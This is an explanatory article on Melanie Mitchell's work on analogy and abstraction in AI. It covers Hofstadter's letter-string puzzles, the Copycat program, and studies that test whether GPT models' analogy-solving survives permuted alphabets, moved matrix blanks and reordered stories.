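# Melanie Mitchell's newsletter on analogy-making and abstraction in AI

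## What Mitchell means by analogy and abstraction

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She has worked on analogy since 1983, when she became a research assistant to Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Her Substack newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, explains AI research to general readers and disputes some of it. In her posts on analogy and abstraction, she repeatedly asks whether an AI system that solves a puzzle has used the general idea that people use to solve it, or has found a shortcut, such as a surface pattern that happens to give the right answer. Most of the systems she discusses are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text.

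Mitchell has come back to the subject in post after post. The main ones, in order of date and with the question she takes up in each, are:

- *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* (early 2023): can machines form concepts from a handful of examples, as people do with the coloured-grid puzzles of François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)?
- *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2023): do LLMs reason abstractly, or do they match new problems to text they have already met?
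- *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024): how are people trying to win the prize for solving ARC, and what would a win mean?
- *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (October 2024): how well does the reasoning of LLMs hold up when researchers vary the problems?
- *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (December 2024): what follows from the high ARC score of OpenAI's model o3?
- *LLMs and World Models*, in two parts (February 2025): do LLMs build internal models of the world their text describes?
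- *AI learns to reason (or does it?)* (March 2025): is "reasoning" the right word for what newer models do?
- *Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?* (October 2025): what does accuracy alone leave out?

Mitchell gives her fullest definitions in a review article, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She uses "abstracting a concept" to mean extending it to new situations, including ones far removed from anything visible. For example, someone who understands bridges over rivers can also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song or a plan to bridge the gender gap, and can say what is on either side of that gap. People extend concepts in this way by analogy, mapping the essence of one situation onto another. They also make an analogy when a friend describes an experience and they reply that the same thing once happened to them, although the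 two events had little in common on the surface. Mitchell therefore regards analogy as an everyday and mostly unnoticed activity, and she adopts Hofstadter's definition of a concept as "a package of analogies".

In 2021 Mitchell told Quanta Magazine, in *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, that a deep neural network could look at millions of pictures of bridges and never get from them to the idea of bridging the gender gap. Today's language models discuss bridge loans and gender gaps fluently, so using these phrases no longer distinguishes people from machines. Mitchell uses puzzles to investigate whether that fluency rests on humanlike concepts, which is harder to determine.

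### The letter-string world

In the early 1980s Hofstadter invented a family of puzzles that use only letters. For example, if the string abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? The solver must "do the same thing" to a new string, and the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same.

In *The Copycat Project*, a 1995 book chapter, Hofstadter and Mitchell explain why they chose such a small world. The alphabet has a fixed order, so "successor" can represent any relation between different things, like "parent of", "neighbour of" or "employed by". A run like abc can represent a group held together by such a relation, like a family or a neighbourhood. Successorship and sameness are enough to build an inexhaustible variety of structures. Hofstadter and Mitchell left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words a string might spell, and arithmetical facts such as t coming eleven places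 after i, because these are specific to letters and they wanted to study analogy in general. They thought its workings would be clearer in this small world than in any realistic domain.

Three problems, all of which start from abc changing to abd, give the flavour.

If abc changes to abd, almost everyone says that ijk should change to ijl. People naturally describe the first change as replacing the rightmost letter with its successor in the alphabet, and that description applies directly to ijk.

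If abc changes to abd, applying the same rule literally to mrrjjj gives mrrjjk, which ignores the grouping of the j's. Changing the whole group to the next letter gives mrrkkk, but m, r and j are not in alphabetical order as a, b and c are. The group lengths do form a sequence, with one m, two r's and three j's. If 1-2-3 corresponds to a-b-c, the last group should grow to four letters, giving mrrjjjj. In her 2020 essay *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, Mitchell says people sometimes find this kind of answer hard to discover but tend to prefer it once someone has pointed it out.

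The obvious rule fails on the third target, xyz, because z has no successor. Most people treat the alphabet as circular and answer xya. A subtler answer, wyz, comes from matching a, the first letter of the alphabet, with z, the last. Then c corresponds to x, and xyz is read from right to left. In that direction the letters run backwards through the alphabet, so "successor" becomes "predecessor" and x becomes w. Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, trace this answer to three parallel replacements of first by last, right by left, and successor by predecessor. They use the term *conceptual slippage* for replacing one concept with a related one so that an analogy fits.

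None of these answers is strictly correct, because any number of rules describe the single change from abc to abd. A solver who reads it as "replace the last letter with d" gets ijd, and one who reads it as "turn every c into d" leaves ijk unchanged. Both answers fit the puzzle. Yet when Hofstadter and Mitchell surveyed people, such "smart-aleck" answers were rare, and even those who gave them found them less compelling. People agree less on harder problems. If aabc changes to aabd, many people are content to change ijkk to ijll, while those who also want to account for the doubled a most often answer hjkk. A score on a letter-string test therefore measures agreement with the people who wrote or answered it, which is reasonable to measure but differs from correctness in arithmetic.

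### How Copycat works

Mitchell's doctoral project under Hofstadter was Copycat, a four-part program that solves letter-string problems by a process meant to resemble human thought.

The first is a network of about 60 concepts, among them the letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can slip into the other, and the lengths change during a run. Each concept also has an activation level, which jumps when the program finds an instance of the concept and then decays, slowly for abstract concepts and quickly for shallow ones. Some links have a label that is itself a concept. "Opposite" labels the link between left and right and the one between successor and predecessor, so both links shorten when "opposite" becomes active.

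The second part is the workspace, which starts with only the letters of the three strings. The program then builds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and correspondences between items in different strings. Small pieces of code called codelets do all of this. Some only estimate whether a structure looks promising, while others build structures or break them up. The third part is a pool of waiting codelets, from which the program picks one at a time at random, with odds weighted by urgency. Active concepts add codelets to the pool that search for more instances of the same concept. What the program has found so far therefore affects what it looks for next, without a central routine directing the search.

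The last component is temperature, a number that controls how random the program's choices are. It falls as the structures in the workspace become more numerous and coherent. Suppose one letter is twice as salient as another. At a medium temperature, a codelet is twice as likely to attend to the more salient letter. At a high temperature the odds are nearly equal, and at a low temperature they are much higher than two to one. The program therefore explores widely at first and commits to a reading only as a consistent one forms. Temperature can rise again if a reading fails. Hofstadter and Mitchell later noticed that the final temperature could serve as a rough measure of how good the program's answer was.

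Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988), in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, printed the stages of a run on the target ssrrqqpp. Codelets had to bond the identical letters and group them before the program could detect that the groups run backwards through the alphabet. By then it had already matched the a of abc with the single first s. A rival match, between a and the whole group of s's, replaced that one because it rested on four points of comparison instead of one and drew on more abstract concepts. Another rival, between a and the p's at the far end, was just as strong and, they write, lost only by chance. The program then described the change to abc as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", translated the rule using the slippages it had accumulated (letter to group and successor to predecessor), and answered ssrrqqoo. If the match with the p's had won, the answer would have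 been ttrrqqpp, which other runs often produced.

Slippage needs a reason in the situation, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call pressure. In the xyz problem, a match between the first letter of the alphabet and the last activates the concept "opposite", which brings successor and predecessor close enough for one to replace the other. Nothing in ijk creates that pressure, and the same slippages there would yield hjk, an answer they call "downright bizarre".

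Mitchell continued to believe that making an analogy resembles perceiving, in that a situation activates concepts a person already has, and these change how the person sees it. She also continued to believe that a useful concept must be flexible. She acknowledges that the program learned none of its concepts, which she and Hofstadter built in by hand, and that it was always given the two situations to compare, whereas a person would have to recall a relevant one. Its preferences among answers largely matched those of the people she surveyed, but it fell well short of what people can do with letter strings, and she and Hofstadter never worked out how to extend it to domains that matter outside the laboratory.

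The main rival account is the structure-mapping theory of the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other, and says that people prefer to map connected systems of relations over isolated ones. Mitchell accepts this but objects to the computer model, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which takes finished logical descriptions of two situations and aligns them. The Golden Gate Bridge can be described as an object or as a relation between San Francisco and Marin County, depending on what one wants to compare it with, so in her view describing and mapping have to happen together, as they do in Copycat. She also doubts that the engine's near-exhaustive search through possible matches would scale. The engine's builders have replied to the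 criticism, and some versions revise their descriptions when a match scores badly, though Mitchell considers the revisions limited.

### GPT-3 and the letter strings

In 2020 OpenAI gave Mitchell access to GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. She tried Copycat's problems on it, and it did abysmally. Readers on Twitter told her to put spaces between the letters because of how GPT-3 divides its input, and it began to give right answers. She joked that Copycat was "toast". When others cited her posts as evidence of humanlike cognition, she ran a more systematic test. She gave GPT-3 each prompt five times, refreshed the page between trials, and recorded only the first line of each reply. Some prompts contained only the problem, which is known as zero-shot, while others began with one or more solved examples.

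Zero-shot, GPT-3 failed. On a problem with doubled letters it never produced a letter string at all, and once it replied, "It's a trick question." With examples the results were uneven:

| Type of problem | Solved examples in the prompt | Answer Mitchell was looking for | Times given, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three letters in sequence | 1 | ijl | 5 |
| Six letters in sequence | 2 | rstuvx | 0 |
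| Seven letters in sequence | 3 | efghijl | 5 |
| Three doubled letters | 1 | mmnnpp | 5 |
| Four doubled letters | 1 | qqrrssuu | 2 |
| Five doubled letters | 2 | eeffgghhjj | 1 |
| Three quadrupled letters | 3 | rrrrssssuuuu | 0 |
| "Cleaning up" a string | 2 | xyz | 5 |
| "Cleaning up", a trickier version | 2 | mnop | 1 |
| "Cleaning up", a trickier version | 3 | jklmn | 4 |

When the letter to remove was at the start of the string, GPT-3 left it there on all five trials. It never found an answer like mrrjjjj. But it solved a problem that looks no easier on every trial, where the string parses as s, st, stu and should end in stuv. It also solved a longer problem of the same type on four of five trials. Its answers for xyz varied widely.

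Five trials per prompt is a small sample, and Mitchell called the performance mixed and often surprising. Her deeper objection was to giving GPT-3 solved examples. People do not study solved analogies before making one, so she thought needing them defeated the purpose of analogy. The examples also make the result harder to interpret, since GPT-3 might have copied the pattern of earlier answers without using the "abc changes to abd" part, a possibility she did not test. She guessed that robust, humanlike analogy would need something quite different from a statistical language model. GPT-3 had failed without examples, but in 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that a later version solved letter-string problems without them.

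### Reasoning and remembered patterns

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Mitchell puts the suspicion about copying in more general terms. She uses "reasoning" as an umbrella term for deduction, induction, analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems, often in several steps. Reasoning typically requires abstraction because it has to apply beyond a single case. For example, someone who can reason about addition can do 23 + 37 and any other sum, and can soon learn to add in a different number base.

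An LLM might instead solve a problem by matching it to similar text from its training. The distinction matters to Mitchell because a system that reasons abstractly should cope with unfamiliar problems, while one that leans on remembered patterns can fail on them without warning, however well it scored before. In one of her examples, Horace He tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on programming challenges. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021, when its training data ended, and none out of ten from after. In another, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out what snippets of Python code would print. It was very accurate, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they described an invented language identical to Python except that it counts the items in a list from one instead of zero. GPT-4 often stayed above chance on such altered tasks, and Wu and colleagues place reasoning and memory on a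 continuum rather than concluding that the model only memorises.

Mitchell conceded in 2023 that people, too, reason better about familiar things. But she argued that people can also set content aside when they have the time and a motive, and that nobody had yet shown systematically that LLMs can. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model, an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Two months later, her summary of such models for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) began with "It works." She still wanted "the right answer for the right reason", so that people could trust a model in areas where nobody can easily check its answers.

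## Testing whether analogy survives a change of surface

A later version of GPT-3 did much better on analogies than the one Mitchell tested in 2020. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. They gave it four kinds of analogy problem without solved examples, and it matched or beat people on most of them. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that had appeared without direct training on such problems. Mitchell and Martha Lewis, of the University of Amsterdam, then tested how much of that ability would remain if they changed what the problems looked like.

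### The evidence for an emergent ability

Webb and colleagues invented one of the four tasks, the digit matrix. It is a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rules behind a three-by-three grid of shapes and fill in its empty corner. In a simple digit matrix, the rows might be 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank. The digits in each row rise by two, so the answer is 9. Harder matrices combine up to three rules or use a logical rule, such as one column containing every digit that appears in the other two.

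GPT-3 beat the average of 40 UCLA students on every type of matrix, although the best student made no mistakes. The types that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, which Webb and colleagues read as a sign of a humanlike process. The correlation across 32 subtypes was 0.39, so the resemblance was fairly loose.

For letter strings they recruited 57 students and used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled sequence. They made problems harder by adding generalizations, their term for further differences between the example and the target. The target might have doubled letters, run backwards, or have an x after every letter. A problem that changes abcd to abce and then asks about ijkl has no generalizations, while one that changes abc to abd and asks about llxkkxjjxiix has all three. GPT-3 was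 more accurate than the students overall, mainly because of its lead on problems with no generalization, and both did worse with each one added. GPT-3 also did well when the target was a series of words such as "cold cool warm", where the last word should become "hot".

GPT-3's letter-string scores fell when Webb and colleagues wrote the problem as a full sentence or left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern". Even the lower scores were within the students' range.

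On word analogies, GPT-3 did as well as or better than 57 people recruited online in one test, and it scored above the estimated average for American high-school students on questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam. It was weaker on stories, where it had to choose which of two candidates shared a source story's pattern of cause and effect. Of 54 students, 15 chose correctly every time, while GPT-3 was not reliably better than chance when the stories were about different subjects. GPT-4 did better in a preliminary test.

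Webb and colleagues also tried a classic problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. At first, GPT-3 missed the standard solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. It found that solution after reading a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress by several roads, and it could match the corresponding parts of the two stories. When the general's story was no longer in its input, it gave its earlier answer again.

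The argument that GPT-3 was genuinely reasoning relied heavily on the digit matrices. Webb and colleagues had created these problems for the study, so they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. The researchers did not claim that the model had acquired its ability as people do. They called the ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence" because it came from predicting text that people had written.

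### Keeping the relation and changing the surface

A particular puzzle about ijkl may never have been published, but GPT-3's training text certainly included the alphabet in its usual order. GPT-3 might have relied on that order without having a general idea of "successor". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tried to separate these possibilities. A solver that uses the abstract relation should do about as well on variants that need the same relation. If it depends on a shortcut or on resemblance to its training text, its accuracy should drop.

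The reasoning is the same as in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a version of Python that counts from one. The reasoning holds only if the variant is no harder in some other way, so Lewis and Mitchell also gave the variants to people and checked separately that the models understood the new format. They left out word analogies, which they thought LLMs probably solve through regularities in how the models represent single words.

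For letter strings they used permuted alphabets, with some of the letters moved, and symbol alphabets, which are ordered lists of other characters. The solver always saw the alphabet along with the problem. Here is one puzzle in all three forms, with the first eight characters of each alphabet:

| Alphabet | Order shown to the solver | Example | Target | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | `a b c d e f g h` | `a b` changes to `a c` | `f g` | `f h` |
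| Permuted (d and h swapped) | `a b c h e f g d` | `a b` changes to `a c` | `f g` | `f d` |
| Symbol | `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $` | `* @` changes to `* %` | `# ~` | `# $` |

In each case the last character gives way to the next one in the list.

### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell made 28 permuted alphabets, by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and nine symbol alphabets. They recruited 263 people online, gave each 14 problems, and rejected the work of four who failed attention checks. They also gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three prompt wordings. The models scored highest with a prompt that contained no solved example, and lower with a prompt modelled on the human instructions, which included one.

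The models mostly passed the comprehension check, which asked for the letter just after or just before a given one. When the permutation had moved one of the two letters, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time, while GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time. Both models always named the next symbol correctly in the symbol alphabets.

They were much less accurate on the analogies themselves. These are the averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

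| Solver | No generalization | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On problems with no generalization, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all on symbols. This breakdown by alphabet is needed to show that changing the alphabet lowered accuracy, because the averages combine familiar and unfamiliar alphabets.

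The evidence is weaker for harder problems. With one generalization, people's accuracy also dropped substantially on symbols. People averaged slightly higher than GPT-3 on these problems, but the averages aren't directly comparable, because GPT-3's leaves out the symbol problems. OpenAI had withdrawn the model before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on them. With three generalizations, people and models did badly on every alphabet, so we can't tell from their scores whether a solver has a general idea of succession.

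Lewis and Mitchell got much the same results as Webb and colleagues when they repeated the original tests on GPT-3, but their human participants did better than Webb's UCLA students on the simplest problems. On those problems, Lewis and Mitchell's participants beat all three models even with the ordinary alphabet. So the two studies' results differ on whether GPT-3 is better than people at letter-string problems partly because they tested different people under somewhat different conditions.

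Scoring is another difficulty. Webb and colleagues used their own intuition to decide which answers were correct, and Lewis and Mitchell kept that definition, so answers that followed a different rule, such as ijke where ijkm was expected, counted as errors. Lewis and Mitchell checked a sample of errors on the simplest problems and found that 39% of people's wrong answers followed an alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Crediting those answers would raise people's score to roughly 85% and GPT-4's to roughly 57%. This correction is rough because the sample did not mirror how often each error occurred, but the gap looks too large to be explained by scoring alone.

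GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, a mistake very few people made. We would expect this if the models relied partly on the familiar order. But a permuted alphabet may test more than analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that it also tests counting.

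### Moving the blank in a matrix

The digit matrices had been the best evidence that GPT-3 could handle new problems. Lewis and Mitchell changed them in two ways. In one version, the blank could be in any of the nine cells, whereas Webb and colleagues had always put it at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 301 people, each of whom was given ten matrices of a single version.

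| Solver | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat people on the original matrices but did far worse than people when the blank was moved. When asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly for all nine positions, so it had understood the format. GPT-3.5 was right for only six, so confusion about the task may explain part of its drop.

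This is perhaps the clearest result in the study, because the rules are the same wherever the blank is, and people had no more trouble with the moved blank than with the original. A likely explanation, which Lewis and Mitchell did not test, is that a blank in the last cell lets a language model continue a text from where it stops, as it was trained to do, while a blank in the middle also requires it to use what comes afterwards.

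Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference, which seems odd because symbols hurt performance most on the letter-string problems. But Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out matrices in which the digits rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining rules depend on which items match and which differ. A solver can apply them to unfamiliar characters without learning a new sequence, whereas the successor and predecessor problems in the symbol alphabets required learning one. So unfamiliar characters alone do not seem to have been the obstacle.

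### Reordering and rewording the stories

The story problems came from earlier work by Dedre Gentner and colleagues. In one of them, a mule named Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants some to find out if he is right. He cannot reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, Cindy thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check her hunch, but she cannot afford them. In the other candidate, Cindy wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The events are nearly the same, but her low opinion of the records now follows her disappointment instead of being the reason she wanted them.

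GPT-4 got all 18 such problems right when the matching story came first and 13 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell had noticed the same bias in Webb and colleagues' data, where the scores were 16 and 11. The 245 people they tested chose correctly 78% of the time in either order.

The correct story often followed the source sentence by sentence, so Lewis and Mitchell also suspected that a solver could pick it out by its form. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove that resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. They say that 18 stories are too few to establish whether GPT-4's larger drop is statistically significant. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate than people on both versions. The order effect is better evidence of a difference between GPT-4 and people, since people showed no sign of it.

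### How far the results reach

In a summary for the University of Amsterdam (2025), Lewis said that the models' reasoning is "less about true abstract understanding and more about pattern matching". The experiments better support the paper's more careful claim that LLMs may have some capacity for abstract reasoning but often lack a robust one. GPT-4's accuracy stayed well above zero on problems that a random guess would almost never solve. It was nearly 48%, for example, when the blank was moved.

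The results also cover only OpenAI models, all now several generations old. The title of the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), reflects this by replacing "Large Language Models" with "GPT Models". Lewis and Mitchell tried two later versions of GPT-4 on the matrices and stories, and neither was more accurate. They tested no reasoning models and did not ask any model to work step by step, because they were checking a claim about zero-shot ability with simple prompts. They agreed with Webb and colleagues that this was the most appropriate way to test analogy. Their figures therefore don't show how well a current model does when it reasons step by step. Reasoning models can also lose a lot of accuracy, though. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues found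 that DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2% when they made a set of matrix problems noisier.

Robustness is worth testing in other models too because, as Lewis told the Santa Fe Institute (2025), models will regularly be used in situations unlike their training data. If a model's score drops on a variant, its original score depended partly on something other than the intended relation. Identifying that other factor takes further experiments.

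### Children, adults and models

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024), which Mitchell also co-authored, used easier problems and models from several companies. The study compared 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine with 55 runs each of Claude 3.5, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The people and models were given five problems in the Latin alphabet, then the equivalent five in Greek letters and in a list of keyboard symbols. The first problem was "if ab changes to ac, what does gh change to?" The children, who attended a Montessori school in the Netherlands, were told that the Greek letters and symbols were a "secret code". The models were given the names of the Greek letters (alpha, beta and so on) because they could recite the alphabet in that form.

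Stevenson and colleagues report these average accuracies in the October 2025 version of the paper:

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 79% | 74% | 27% |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children with the familiar alphabet and 19 points lower with symbols. The children got about a third of the problems wrong, but they did no worse when the characters were unfamiliar. This makes the comparison more informative than one with adults alone, because it shows that even modest skill at these puzzles can carry over to new characters.

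Parts of the procedure favored the models. The earlier questions and the models' own answers stayed in the prompt, so the models could learn from one alphabet to the next, and Stevenson and colleagues reported results for the best of five prompt formats. But each reply was limited to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to work anything out in writing. The study was also small, with five problems per alphabet and one school.

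To find out why the models failed, Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately. All the models could repeat a character in any alphabet. In the symbol list, they could sometimes move forward one place but had trouble moving back one or forward two. This fits the matrix results, where symbols did little harm as long as the rules did not depend on order. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models could not build a working representation of a new alphabet on the spot, even when given the list.

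Claude 3.5 does not fit that explanation very well. When asked only which symbol came before or after another, it did about as well with the symbol list as with the Latin alphabet, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o could likewise find neighbouring letters in Greek but solved fewer of the analogies. Lewis and Mitchell had found the same in GPT-4, which could name the next letter in a permuted alphabet and still fail to use it in an analogy.

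## What failure on an unfamiliar alphabet shows

Lewis and Mitchell take GPT-4's failures on unfamiliar alphabets as evidence that its success with the ordinary alphabet did not come from a general ability to reason by analogy. Their inference runs roughly like this:

1. An analogy in an unfamiliar alphabet takes the same reasoning as one in the ordinary alphabet, and nothing extra that a model might lack.
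2. People solve both about equally well, at least when the problems are simple, while the models do much worse with the unfamiliar alphabet.
3. So the models' success with the ordinary alphabet rested on something narrower than general analogical reasoning, probably on resemblance to their training text.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu think the unfamiliar alphabets also require counting. Even if they don't, a model might have an ability but fail to use it on a particular test.

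### The first counterexamples

Mitchell criticised the preprint by Webb and colleagues in her newsletter in January 2023. According to Hodel and West, she presented letter-string problems on which GPT-3 made errors unlike those people make, and she doubted that the digit matrices were as hard as Raven's matrices. She also objected to using the word "accuracy" for problems with no single right answer.

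Later that year, Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington followed with a more systematic set of counterexamples. A revised version, *Response* (Hodel and West, 2024), adds tests on people. Hodel and West shuffled the whole alphabet into the order x y l k w b f z t n j r and so on, and moved the last letter of the string forward two places instead of one. `x y l k` then becomes `x y l b`, and the solver has to turn `t n j r` into `t n j a`.

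GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of these problems in four of the six types. It did about as well as before only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the string. The 121 students whom Hodel and West tested stayed accurate throughout.

Webb had seen the GPT-3 results before Hodel and West tested anyone, and expected people to find the altered problems much harder too, but the students' scores contradicted this. In a later experiment by Webb and colleagues, however, 97 people given shuffled-alphabet problems with a two-letter step did significantly worse than 99 others given problems with a one-letter step. The wider step seems to add its own difficulty for some people, so the problems with a one-letter step are the cleaner test.

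Hodel and West also disputed the term "zero-shot". Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that GPT-3's training data might have included letter-string puzzles, since a number of web pages discuss them. In reply, Webb and colleagues pointed to the tasks they had invented themselves, such as the digit matrices.

Unlike Webb and colleagues, Hodel and West did not treat the comparison with people as evidence about GPT-3. They point out that adults would probably beat children on these problems, and nobody would conclude from this that children cannot reason. They used the students' scores only to check that the altered problems were fair. Their check that GPT-3 understood the new format was rather lenient. It required only that accuracy stay above 30% of the original level, and on predecessor problems in the new alphabet accuracy fell below even that. Lewis and Mitchell's method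 of asking for the next or previous letter is more convincing.

### Does a shuffled alphabet require counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu published their reply as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025. They argue that using a shuffled alphabet requires converting each letter into its position in the list. That takes precise counting, which language models have difficulty with. If they are right, GPT-4's failure shows a weakness in counting and provides little evidence about its ability to make analogies.

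Here is the whole alphabet that Hodel and West used, with each letter's position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | y | l | k | w | b | f | z | t | n | j | r | q |
| Position | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Letter | a | h | v | g | m | u | o | p | d | i | c | s | e |

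If `b f z t` changes to `b f z n`, what does `p d i c` change to?

A solver who counts will find that b, f, z and t are letters 6, 7, 8 and 9, and that n is letter 10, so 6 7 8 9 has become 6 7 8 10. The letters p, d, i and c are 21, 22, 23 and 24, and the same change gives 21 22 23 25, which is `p d i s`.

A solver can also get the answer without using the numbers. In the list, n comes right after t, so the last letter was replaced by its successor. The letter right after c is s, so the answer is again `p d i s`.

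To test their explanation, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python code. They did not tell it to count, but it usually looked up each letter's position, compared the positions, and applied the difference to the new string. With code, it was about as accurate as people. When they told it not to run code, it got 22.5% right, almost the same as the 21.7% for GPT-4 without the tool. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it reasoned in writing before answering, but it was still less accurate than people.

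Other results also suggest that GPT-4 failed because it had trouble counting. It correctly gave the distance between letters up to two places apart in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time. In ten problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, it used code to measure the gap only once. It solved that problem but got the other nine wrong because it assumed the gap was one. Hodel and West's problems had been online since 2023, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training, but with code it did just as well on a newly shuffled alphabet.

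Lewis and Mitchell reply that nobody has to know that b is the sixth letter in order to solve the problem. It is enough to understand "successor" and "predecessor" and to see what they mean in the list provided. They add that counting positions goes against the spirit of the letter-string world, from which Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately excluded arithmetic. They also point out that code helped less when the task was to fix a sequence with one wrong letter or to sort a jumbled one. The preprint by Webb and colleagues lists the errors that GPT-4 made with code, on 20 problems of each type:

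| Type of change | Errors out of 20 | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 9 | 0 |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | 1 | 0 |
| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | 4 | 0 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 2 | 1 |
| Fix the sequence | 20 | 16 |
| Sort | 14 | 6 |

Fixing and sorting problems account for 34 of the 50 errors. Sorting a list of positions is very easy for a computer, so the difficulty with those problems was probably in recognising what kind of change the example showed. Code did not remove that difficulty, which is different from counting. But Webb and colleagues say the pattern across problem types was reasonably close to people's, except on sequences that skipped a letter. The comparison is only rough because there were so few problems of each type.

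Counting also seems an odd name for what GPT-4 lacked on the problems with a one-letter step, since it could nearly always name the next letter in Lewis and Mitchell's check. But an analogy also requires the solver to see t replaced by n and notice that n is the letter after t. GPT-4's poor score on distances suggests that noticing a relation was harder for it than applying one it had been told to use. The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and most of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets were less thoroughly shuffled. If it holds, the weakness is hard to dismiss as a side issue, because noticing a familiar relation in unfamiliar material is a large part of what Mitchell means by making an analogy.

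Difficulty with counting also can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in a digit matrix, or why it tended to choose whichever story came first. Webb and colleagues offer that explanation only for the altered alphabets.

### Solving the problem another way

GPT-4 with code did get the answers. Does a solver lack the concept if it reaches them by a different valid method?

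Webb and colleagues concede that people do not solve these puzzles by writing code. But they argue that GPT-4 turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, as people do all the time. Psychologists call this re-representation, and it is much of what analogy is for. GPT-4 also chose the conversion itself.

This is a fair point, and the rule against arithmetic does not really answer it, because that rule constrains the puzzles and a solver can number the letters anyway. Someone who wrote the numbers out on paper would still have to see that the last item had moved up by one and that the same should happen to `p d i c`.

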